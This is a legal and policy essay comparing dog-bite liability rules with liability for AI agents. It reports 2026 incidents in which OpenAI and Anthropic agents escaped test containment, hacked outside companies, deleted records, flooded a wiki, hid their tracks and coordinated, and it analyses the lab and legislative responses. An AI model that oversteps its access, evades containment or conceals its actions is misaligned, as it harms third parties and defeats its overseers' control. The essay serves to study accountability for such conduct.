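A high number does not by itself make a ban a bad policy. Serious bites are rare, so any rule that applies to all dogs of a breed, even a leash rule, affects many dogs for each injury it prevents. But a ban may lead to harmless dogs being killed, which is a much greater harm than having to wear a leash. The yearly figures also omit a ban's benefits in later years, when the removed dogs would still have been alive.

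### Misidentified dogs and substitutes

To enforce a breed ban, officials must decide which dogs it covers. British law bans dogs by type, which is judged on physical characteristics rather than pedigree. The animal behaviorist Jo-Rosie Haffenden told Countryfile that a dog counts as an XL Bully if it meets about two-thirds of the criteria, which she called "an extremely wide net". Some Staffordshire bull terriers and mastiff crosses have met that threshold. *Increased Intake and Use of Euthanasia in Dog Shelters in the UK* also notes that people commonly misclassify Staffordshire bull terriers as dangerous dogs.

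Such mistakes harm dogs and owners who pose no unusual danger, and they distort research. If witnesses tend to call any muscular dog a pit bull after it bites someone, pit bulls will appear to cause more bites than they do. The share of injuries in the calculation above will then be too high, and a ban will prevent fewer injuries than predicted.

Owners and breeders can also switch to dogs that are not on the list. STV News' *Has ban on XL Bully dogs made Scots safer* reports fears that the Cane Corso, another large breed, will become the next "status" dog. John Tulloch, who studies hospital admissions for dog bites, warns in Vet Times' *Call to action following increase in dog attacks* that breeders can also quickly change the traits of an existing breed. A law that defines banned dogs by their appearance may therefore soon fail to cover dogs with the same strength and temperament.

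What happened after Britain's 1991 ban is consistent with substitution but does not prove it. A witness, James McNally, told a House of Commons committee that bites by the originally banned types had fallen while attacks by all dogs had risen. The ban may have worked for those types while owners turned to others. But attacks might have risen even more without the ban, and there may have been more dogs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need yearly counts of dogs and bites for each type.

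### Rules that select AI models by category

A law can also regulate AI models by category, such as by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This rule imposes duties on developers and does not ban the models, but a licensing law could use a similar threshold.

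Like a dog's appearance, training compute is an indirect measure of danger. More compute generally produces a more capable model, but the harm an agent can do also depends on its safety training and on what its deployer lets it reach. A small model that can edit a hospital's records may do more damage than a large one that only drafts letters. Deployers can also switch to a model below the compute threshold, as dog owners can switch to a breed that isn't banned. Developers can supply such models by stopping just short of the threshold, using better training methods, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Lawmakers would have to revise the threshold often to keep up, whereas Britain went more than 30 years without adding a breed to its list.

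Misidentification should be less of a problem than with dog breeds, because developers can record how much compute they use, so a regulator would not have to rely on appearance. The regulator would still have to check those records and decide what to count, such as further training by another company.

The comparison with breeds is weakest on testing. A developer can make a thousand copies of a model, order each to break into an imitation computer network, and count how many succeed, all without putting anyone at risk, which nobody can do with a dog. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* proposes a new way to assess the risk that a particular dog will bite, but it still relies on an assessor's judgment. A law on AI could therefore use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and base any restrictions on the results. If a harmless model exceeded the threshold, its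 developer would lose the cost of the test. By contrast, 848 XL Bullies that owners had surrendered to the authorities were put down without any assessment of whether they were dangerous.

Capability testing has limits too. It can show that a model is able to break into a system, but not how often an agent will try to when someone asks it to book a class. Models below the threshold would not have to be tested, even though a deployer could still give them dangerous access. Strict liability would apply to those models.

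## Cases in which AI agents harmed outsiders in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of unrelated businesses during several tests of the hacking skills of leading companies' models. Cutting the test networks off from the internet would have protected outsiders, but that separation had either failed or never existed. These are the best-documented cases of AI agents harming outsiders, although most of the documents come from the companies that controlled the agents.

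### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI trained and hosted the agents in the first case and chose their tasks. It wanted to measure how well they could hack, so it left off many of the safeguards that its public models have. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the trouble began in training. On May 12, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal system, although OpenAI had not set them up to communicate. On May 26, an agent reached the internet without permission. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reports that staff did not notice the first misbehavior for weeks. One team saw notes and forbidden internet access in late May. But when the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the notes. They had the system repaired,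 and the tests resumed.

Starting on July 10, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test data to a public page. OpenAI (2026) adds that they used four accounts belonging to other people on four other services.

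Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said that it had detected the intrusion itself and that an autonomous AI agent system was behind it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized whose agents they were. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on July 19, and staff made the connection the next day.

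OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to models for improving its defenses. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions any payment. Hugging Face's staff had already contained the intrusion and begun to reconstruct it, so Hugging Face bore at least the cost of that work.

### Anthropic's search through its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into another organization's systems. The six runs made up three incidents:

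- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
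- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Control in these cases was divided between Anthropic, which had trained the models and was testing them, and Irregular, an outside firm that had built the test environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies they did have it, and neither company knew. An Irregular spokesperson told Axios that the firm was still investigating (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

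The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not notify the victims until July 27. The two organizations it had reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic wrote that it was working with them to repair the damage, and did not mention compensation.

While collecting records in August for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs that the review had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times. Then it took control of a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the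 model had used up its computing budget.

Anthropic disclosed this incident on September 9 and said it had notified everyone affected. By then it had searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The victim's data had been exposed for seven months before anyone at Anthropic knew.

### A wiki, government websites and October's cases

On September 4, researchers at the Nightingale Collective, a safety group, reported that OpenAI agents had turned a German-language wiki for programmers into a message board. Muncaster puts the number of posts at about 18,000. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators noticed the pages before the researchers did and began deleting them in June. The main visible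 harm was the loss of the moderators' time, and nobody is known to have paid them for it.

The Next Web reports that the episode happened in May and that OpenAI officials had known of it for weeks without making it public. OpenAI acknowledged this and promised a framework for reporting such behavior.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no access to private information and no changes to the commission's systems. In a separate investigation, the research lab Transluce found that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried to hack a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and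 the department found no damage. Transluce also found misuse of other federal and state websites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples including a model that ran commands on someone else's server, one that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and one that accessed data without the required token or payment. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic notified all of those agencies. It described the real-world effects as minimal. Some of the actions took place while staff were using Claude for their own work rather than during testing.

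### Agents that someone else was running

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, publicly reported harm it had noticed in a different set of tests, which it was running itself on Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did in such tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic had supplied the model with its safeguards against hacking switched off, so both Anthropic and the institute had some control.

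The deployer was an ordinary customer in the two cases described earlier, the gym waitlist and the deleted PocketOS database. Cases like these are probably underrepresented. A large developer stores its agents' activity and can have a model search millions of records, but a small deployer may keep no logs and has little reason to report harming somebody. The number of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore does not show that their agents are more dangerous than those of companies that have reported nothing.

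None of the labs' own reports estimates the victims' losses in dollars, and Anthropic withheld the names of most organizations its models had affected. In July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

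Outside investigators have only partly filled these gaps. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that METR wrote 91 pages on the Hugging Face break-in with incomplete access to OpenAI's data. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group that investigated separately, found that roughly 700 agents had acted together and often tried to cover their tracks. According to Fortune, OpenAI set the terms of METR's review and limited it to about a week of activity. In a September 9 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader, covering records from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information.

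### The three rules applied

The table shows how each liability rule would apply to these cases if the law compensated strangers for lost data and money, which American tort law often does not do. The entries are estimates based on the published facts, and no court has decided any of these cases.

| Case | Keeper | One-bite rule | Negligence | Keeper-style strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
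| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Probably liable if the warning in late May counts as the company's knowledge | Probably liable, because it ran the tests without its usual monitoring | Liable |
| Three incidents found in July | Anthropic, perhaps with Irregular | Doubtful, because neither knew of an earlier break-in | Probably liable, because nobody checked that the tests were offline | Liable |
| January incident | Anthropic, perhaps with its testing partner | Doubtful, for the same reason | Probably liable, because the command for quitting also failed | Liable |
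| UK institute's tests | The institute, perhaps with Anthropic | Depends on what each knew before the tests | Uncertain, because internet access was the institute's normal practice | Liable |
| German wiki | OpenAI | Liable only for posts made after staff had warning | Uncertain | Liable for any loss the site can prove |
| Government websites and October's cases | OpenAI or Anthropic | Little or nothing to compensate | Little or nothing to compensate | Little or nothing to compensate |
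| Gym waitlist | Andrew, perhaps with Anthropic | Liable only if the early bookings gave him warning | Possibly liable, because the agent did not need his approval | Liable |
| PocketOS's customers | PocketOS, perhaps with Cursor and Anthropic | Doubtful without an earlier destructive act | Possibly liable, because the agent could delete live data | Liable |

Strict liability changes the result less than one might expect in the labs' most serious cases, because the labs have published lists of precautions they did not take. OpenAI already used a model to monitor agents' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It estimates that the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connection before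 their tests and watched the logs during them.

A negligence claim could still fail. OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it improved its monitoring after the incident, so a jury should not assume that monitoring built beforehand would have worked as well. OpenAI had also tested the isolated environment before the incident, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Neither point would matter under strict liability.

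The one-bite rule protects the earliest victims least. The person whose information Claude read in January was the victim of the first break-in in this series, so the keeper had no similar incident to learn from. But behavior short of an attack can also serve as a warning, as a growl can to a dog's owner. Anthropic had already described milder recklessness in the reports it publishes with new models, including a model that searched for users' credentials without permission. A court might treat that as sufficient warning of the later break-ins, or might consider it too different from an attack on a stranger.

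Where an agent caused no loss, as on most of the government websites, nobody owes damages under any of the rules. Such near misses matter mainly as warnings, because under the one-bite rule or negligence they make the deployer more likely to be held liable if a later incident causes harm.

All three rules also depend on the victim finding out about the harm. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the company that caused the harm held most of the evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event. The firm adds that the affected companies had not identified the activity themselves. Hugging Face had, but the two companies that Anthropic reached had not, so they could not have sued anyone before Anthropic contacted them.

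Strict liability could therefore discourage a company from searching its old records, because it would have to pay for any harm it found. A negligence rule could have the same effect if the records also showed that the company had been careless. Courts could counter this by ordering higher damages when a company has concealed harm or avoided looking for it, and lawmakers could require companies to notify victims. Without such measures, a rule that encourages careful testing could also make voluntary reviews like Anthropic's less common.

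### Charging companies for the tests

Most of the serious cases happened while someone was testing a model, often before its release. Strict liability would make companies pay for harm caused during testing, which it is supposed to encourage. A company could reduce its liability for such incidents by running fewer hacking tests, but it would then know less about what its models could do.

Under strict liability, testers pay only if their tests harm someone, so they have a reason to choose tests that harm nobody. A rough calculation shows how much containment could matter. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, six out of 141,006 harmed outsiders, or about one in 23,500. In the UK institute's tests, where internet access was open, nine out of 43 did. If each harmful run cost outsiders $200,000, a strictly liable tester would expect to pay about $9 a run at the first rate and about $42,000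 at the second. At the second rate, the tester would have a strong financial reason to spend a lot on keeping the model offline.

The two rates are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differed, the first figure leaves out the runs that Anthropic's review had missed, and many of the 141,006 runs may never have had an open connection. But the direction of the difference fits what the companies concluded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default, and to confirm before every test that access is off.

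Some safer methods are also cheap. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the break-in, 93 percent were among those 198. Anthropic now tells testers to confirm that every task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for another way to finish it. A tester that had to pay for any resulting harm would have a reason to find such precautions before anyone listed them.

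A strictly liable company would not save money by skipping the tests if it then released a dangerous model, because it would owe damages for the harm the model did to the public. It could save money by testing less only if it also contained or withheld its models. This argument is weaker for outside evaluators, who do not profit from the release and might stop testing if one escape could bankrupt them. Making the developer pay instead would protect evaluators but give them less reason to be careful.

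An exemption for testing would be hard to define, because a company could label almost any internal use of an agent a test. OpenAI's agents first misbehaved in training, and some of Anthropic's October cases involved ordinary work by its staff.

### When the industry had notice

Under the one-bite rule, which victims a company must pay depends on when it learned of the danger. For OpenAI, the best candidate for that date is late May, when one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. Courts generally treat an employer as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, even if they never tell their managers. OpenAI could answer that the team had seen agents break the rules of a test, not attack another company. Its position became much weaker in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

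Anthropic learned of break-ins by its own models on July 24, when it identified the first three incidents. Other developers had read about both companies' disclosures by the end of that month. Lowenstein Sandler considers two disclosures in nine days too few to establish an industry pattern, but enough to show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, expected more such incidents.

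Any leading lab would struggle to claim after July 2026 that it had no reason to know of this danger. A developer of weaker models could still argue that its agents lacked the necessary skill, at least until it had tested them. That argument will not last long if OpenAI is right that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be as capable.

However, the industry's knowledge was fairly specific. It knew that capable agents may attack outsiders when someone gives them a difficult hacking task, switches off their safeguards and leaves them a way onto the internet. Anthropic considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use. A shop that uses an agent to answer customers' questions would not acquire scienter of similar behavior by reading about Hugging Face. The October disclosure is a more relevant warning for businesses because it covers agents that submitted forms they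 should not have.

The traditional one-bite rule concerns the particular animal, so a court applying it to AI would have to decide whether a new model starts with a clean record. A puppy's owner is not deemed to know it is dangerous merely because its mother bit someone, but a developer has much better evidence about a model's successor. Anthropic built a simulation of the circumstances in which Mythos 5 had published harmful software and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

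Anthropic now knows that the newer models share the tendency, though they seem safer. The simulation may exaggerate it, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The incidents can also understate it. The research model that stopped its attack seemed safer than the others, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same run.

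A sensible rule would presume that a known danger in one model persists in its successor unless the developer has good test results showing otherwise. The developer would then have a reason to test the new model. If every version started with a clean record, the developer could benefit from simply renaming the old one. The presumption should be weaker for another company's model, which may have been trained very differently.

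More incidents would not necessarily strengthen victims' claims. Each new disclosure makes it harder for a lab to deny that it knew of such behavior, but easier to argue that the behavior is normal for advanced models and therefore falls outside section 23 of the Restatement.

### What the companies changed, and why

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records. Before restarting them, it installed a system that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier training for several weeks. Outside testers must now agree to a list of precautions, including having the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin. In October, Anthropic also cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal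 Tests* (Southern, 2026). The UK institute no longer routinely gives models internet access.

OpenAI locked away the research model behind the break-in and paused some training of models it intended to release. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they must stop the activity that triggered it.

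In late August, OpenAI reported that some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, but its largest planned training run remained on hold. It was also setting clearer rules for when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It was investing in automated tests in which its own models continually probe the containment.

The timing suggests that fear of lawsuits does not fully explain these precautions, although supporters of liability might cite them as proof that it makes companies careful. The liability rules did not change between May and August, but the companies learned more, and the public learned more about the companies. Existing negligence law may have contributed, since a company that ignores a published danger is easier to sue, but the companies have published nothing that distinguishes the effect of this motive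 from that of the others.

The companies had several other strong motives. OpenAI had to improve containment to protect itself, because its agents had gained control of part of its computing system. OpenAI and Anthropic were both under government scrutiny, and both say they support slowing the development of advanced AI. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for a coordinated slowdown.

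Some of the work began before the July disclosures. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because it was worried about attackers stealing its models and about its growing internal use of agents. It admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those by outside firms.

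Anthropic reviewed its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. None of Anthropic's own victims had complained by then.

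## Present law, pending bills and insurance for AI agents

The United States has no federal statute on who must pay when an AI agent harms a stranger. Victims must rely on laws made for careless people, defective goods and human hackers. After the break-ins of 2026, members of Congress proposed several rules, most of which would make the developer liable instead of the deployer.

### What an American victim can claim today

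If an agent broke into a small company's server and deleted its customer records, the company's most likely claim would be negligence. It would have to show that the developer or deployer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the agent. Calo, who doubts that courts will adopt strict liability, told Axios that negligence liability can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

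But a court must first find that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Reason (2025) expected two chatbot cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, to provide some clarity. Both concern teenagers who took their own lives after forming close relationships with a chatbot. The *Garcia* court let a product liability claim proceed because the app could count as a product and the claim was about its design, not the ideas it expressed (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that reasoning. Even a clear win for such families would only partly help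 a stranger harmed by an AI agent, because the teenagers were using the product themselves and the harm was physical.

The small company's loss is financial, and tort law rarely makes people compensate strangers for financial losses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, does let victims sue for the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data, and for business lost during an interruption, usually if the total reaches $5,000 in a year. But the act requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, sees a risk that nobody would be liable under current law even when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

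California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the elements of the claim, including carelessness in a negligence case.

Lior thinks that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, such as a driverless car running a red light. An attack on a stranger's server might support the same inference, but a subtle database error probably would not. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face break-in, which could also help later claimants. On October 9, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It specified no penalty, and its statement gives victims no new right to sue.

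Courts also have few precedents for dividing responsibility between a developer and a deployer. Lior would usually hold the leading labs primarily responsible, and companies that host or deploy a model partly responsible if their choices contributed to the harm.

### How strict the American proposals are

The proposal closest to the one-bite rule is the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced it. Hawley had said beforehand that it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the tests in more detail:

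- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is liable if it fails to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knows, or should know, that its agent is able to hack.

The operator's test is even narrower than New York's one-bite rule, which also covers what a keeper should have known. A deployer that never tested its agent would not be liable under it, and neither would Andrew unless he knew what his agent was about to do. The developer's test is much closer to negligence. It concerns what the agent can do rather than what it tends to do, so a developer could not defend itself by saying that its agent had never attacked anyone. It also could not easily claim ignorance if an ordinary test would have revealed the ability.

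The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so victims might recover financial losses that they could not recover through a negligence claim. Hugging Face could perhaps recover the cost of its investigation from OpenAI. The bill also includes criminal penalties, and Murphy has said that executives could face prison. But the bill is limited to hacking, so it would probably not cover an agent that deletes a customer's records using access its deployer gave it.

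The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would apply something like ordinary negligence to more kinds of harm. Developers and deployers would both have a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The AI LEAD Act, which Congress has not passed, would treat AI systems as products. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. The claim for unreasonably dangerous defects amounts to strict liability, but only for a defect. Deployers would face less liability. They could be liable if they modify a system without authorization or misuse it, but they could ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer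 is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Under animal law, by contrast, a dog's keeper cannot escape liability by showing that the breeder is available and solvent.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, victims would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. That would matter to people like the victim of Anthropic's January incident, whom nobody notified for months. States could still enact stronger protections.

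Representative Lori Trahan's proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, is stricter. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Trahan released the bill on October 7 as a discussion draft, a text open for comment before any formal introduction.

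The SAFE AI Act is also a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the final text lets developers defend themselves by proving reasonable care, the rule will be closer to negligence than that description suggests.

A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, S 358, would make developers strictly liable for harm their models cause to people who were not using them. Liability would apply only if the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a person did it, and if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it. A court would therefore still have to judge the model's conduct by human standards, which strict liability for dangerous animals does not require.

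The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model bill for states that aims to give victims of catastrophic harm a remedy "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). According to the institute's summary, the bill rejects the defense that a model "acted on its own". It would treat the development of the most advanced AI models as ultrahazardous, but only if a model causes a catastrophe, and it exempts deployers and users, so the gym customer would get nothing from it.

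Other bills would make developers less liable than they are now. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a developer would not be liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. The reports would have to cover how the developer assesses and reduces foreseeable risks and whether it uses outside evaluators. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would offer developers conditional protection from liability in return for openness about how they train their models, according to VentureBeat (2025).

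| Proposal | Who is liable | Closest rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers, only if reckless or worse or without published reports | Weaker than negligence | Bill |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators who knew | One-bite rule | Introduced |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers without reasonable safeguards | Negligence | Introduced |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Negligence | Discussion draft |
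| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Product liability | Introduced, not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Strict liability | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Probably close to strict liability | Discussion draft |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Developers | Strict liability for humanlike wrongs | Introduced in 2025 |
| Model state bill | Developers of the most advanced models | Strict liability for catastrophes | Template for states |

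None of these proposals would impose keeper-style strict liability. When a lab tests its own model, it is both developer and keeper, so the CLAIM Act and a keeper rule would have the same result. They differ when a business rents a model and gives it too much access. Under the CLAIM Act, the victim could make the developer pay, although the business controlled how the agent was contained. The business would have little more reason to limit its agent's access than it has now, unless the developer could recover part of the damages from it or refuse to serve careless customers.

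A separate model bill from the same institute handles this case differently. Under it, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable for a defective model, with final shares based on how much each contributed to the harm (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The bill would also void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. That would protect small deployers, but it would also prevent a developer from using a contract to make a large deployer pay for the deployer's own poor containment.

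### Lawsuits as a substitute for regulation

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, has made a similar argument. Trump has said that the Justice Department should also intervene if models get out of control.

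This position assumes that existing law would make the creators pay, which many legal experts doubt. The administration's allies are also wary of broad liability. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework that would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools and would avoid open-ended liability rules. The exemption for misuse is compatible with Bessent's statement, because an agent that breaks into a company unprompted is not being misused by a third party. But avoiding open-ended liability could exclude a rule like Trahan's.

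Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, shares the administration's confidence in the courts. At a Senate hearing on September 30, he called the common law "flexible and adaptable" and said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used to hold AI companies accountable. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He expects criminal law to be less useful in some cases because it requires proof of intent.

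In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. An article by the Institute for Law & AI makes a different case for strict liability. It argues that a developer that expects to pay for any harm has to work out what would make its system safe, but if the state must prove that its safety plan was inadequate, it will ask only what it must do to comply.

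Industry has been more comfortable with safety standards than with stricter liability. On September 29, executives signed commitments at the White House that included layers of controls and audits. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but a moral commitment gives an injured stranger no grounds to sue. OpenAI said it supports federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", without mentioning strict liability, and WIRED reported that the company backed the Illinois bill limiting developers' liability.

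### Would liability end open-weight models?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or correct the model, charge users for the risk, or require them to buy insurance. If it had to pay for every later harm, it might stop publishing weights.

Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* argues that New York's RAISE Act would make developers responsible for models that others had deployed independently or modified, and compares this to holding Ford responsible whenever a criminal misuses one of its cars. The RAISE Act is mainly about safety plans and incident reports, so the objection applies better to a bill like the CLAIM Act. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models improve defense and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes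 this.

The objection is weaker if the law excuses developers once somebody else has changed their AI model. The model bill on product liability does so, but only for changes that are substantial and unforeseeable. People already remove safety training from published models, so a developer could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable. A broader exception would protect open-weight developers but could leave victims with a claim only against a user who has no money.

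A keeper rule would mostly avoid the problem for developers, because whoever runs a downloaded model is its keeper. It would instead make open-weight models more expensive for deployers, who could not pass losses to the company that trained the model. The AI LEAD Act would have a similar effect if a foreign developer were beyond the court's reach, because the deployer could then be held liable in its place. An American company building an agent on a Chinese model would therefore have good reason to test the model itself.

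### The European Union

The European Union has made product liability stricter but has not adopted a keeper rule. Member states must incorporate its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider its ability to keep learning when they assess this.

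The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It will also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates can be liable for defects that arise after the sale.

The main difficulty for strangers harmed by agents is that the directive covers only some kinds of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and a lost place on a gym waitlist is not a recognized kind of damage. A deployer that only uses an agent does not count as its manufacturer, although one that substantially modifies it may. Manufacturers can also escape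 liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defense. The directive also does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims obtain evidence and prove that the defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Liability Directive* objected that victims of general-purpose systems would still struggle to prove fault, and recommended strict liability for those systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

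The closest official text to a keeper rule is older than both. In October 2020, the European Parliament adopted a resolution with a draft regulation on the liability of AI operators. Its main features were as follows:

- *Operators.* The frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation. The backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. They roughly match a deployer and a developer that hosts its model.
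- *Strict liability.* Operators of the high-risk systems on an official list would pay even if they had been diligent or the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control, would excuse them.
- *Other systems.* Operators would be liable only for fault, but they would have to prove that they were not at fault.
- *Limits.* Compensation would stop at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious nonmaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss.
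- *Insurance.* Operators of high-risk systems would have to carry liability cover.

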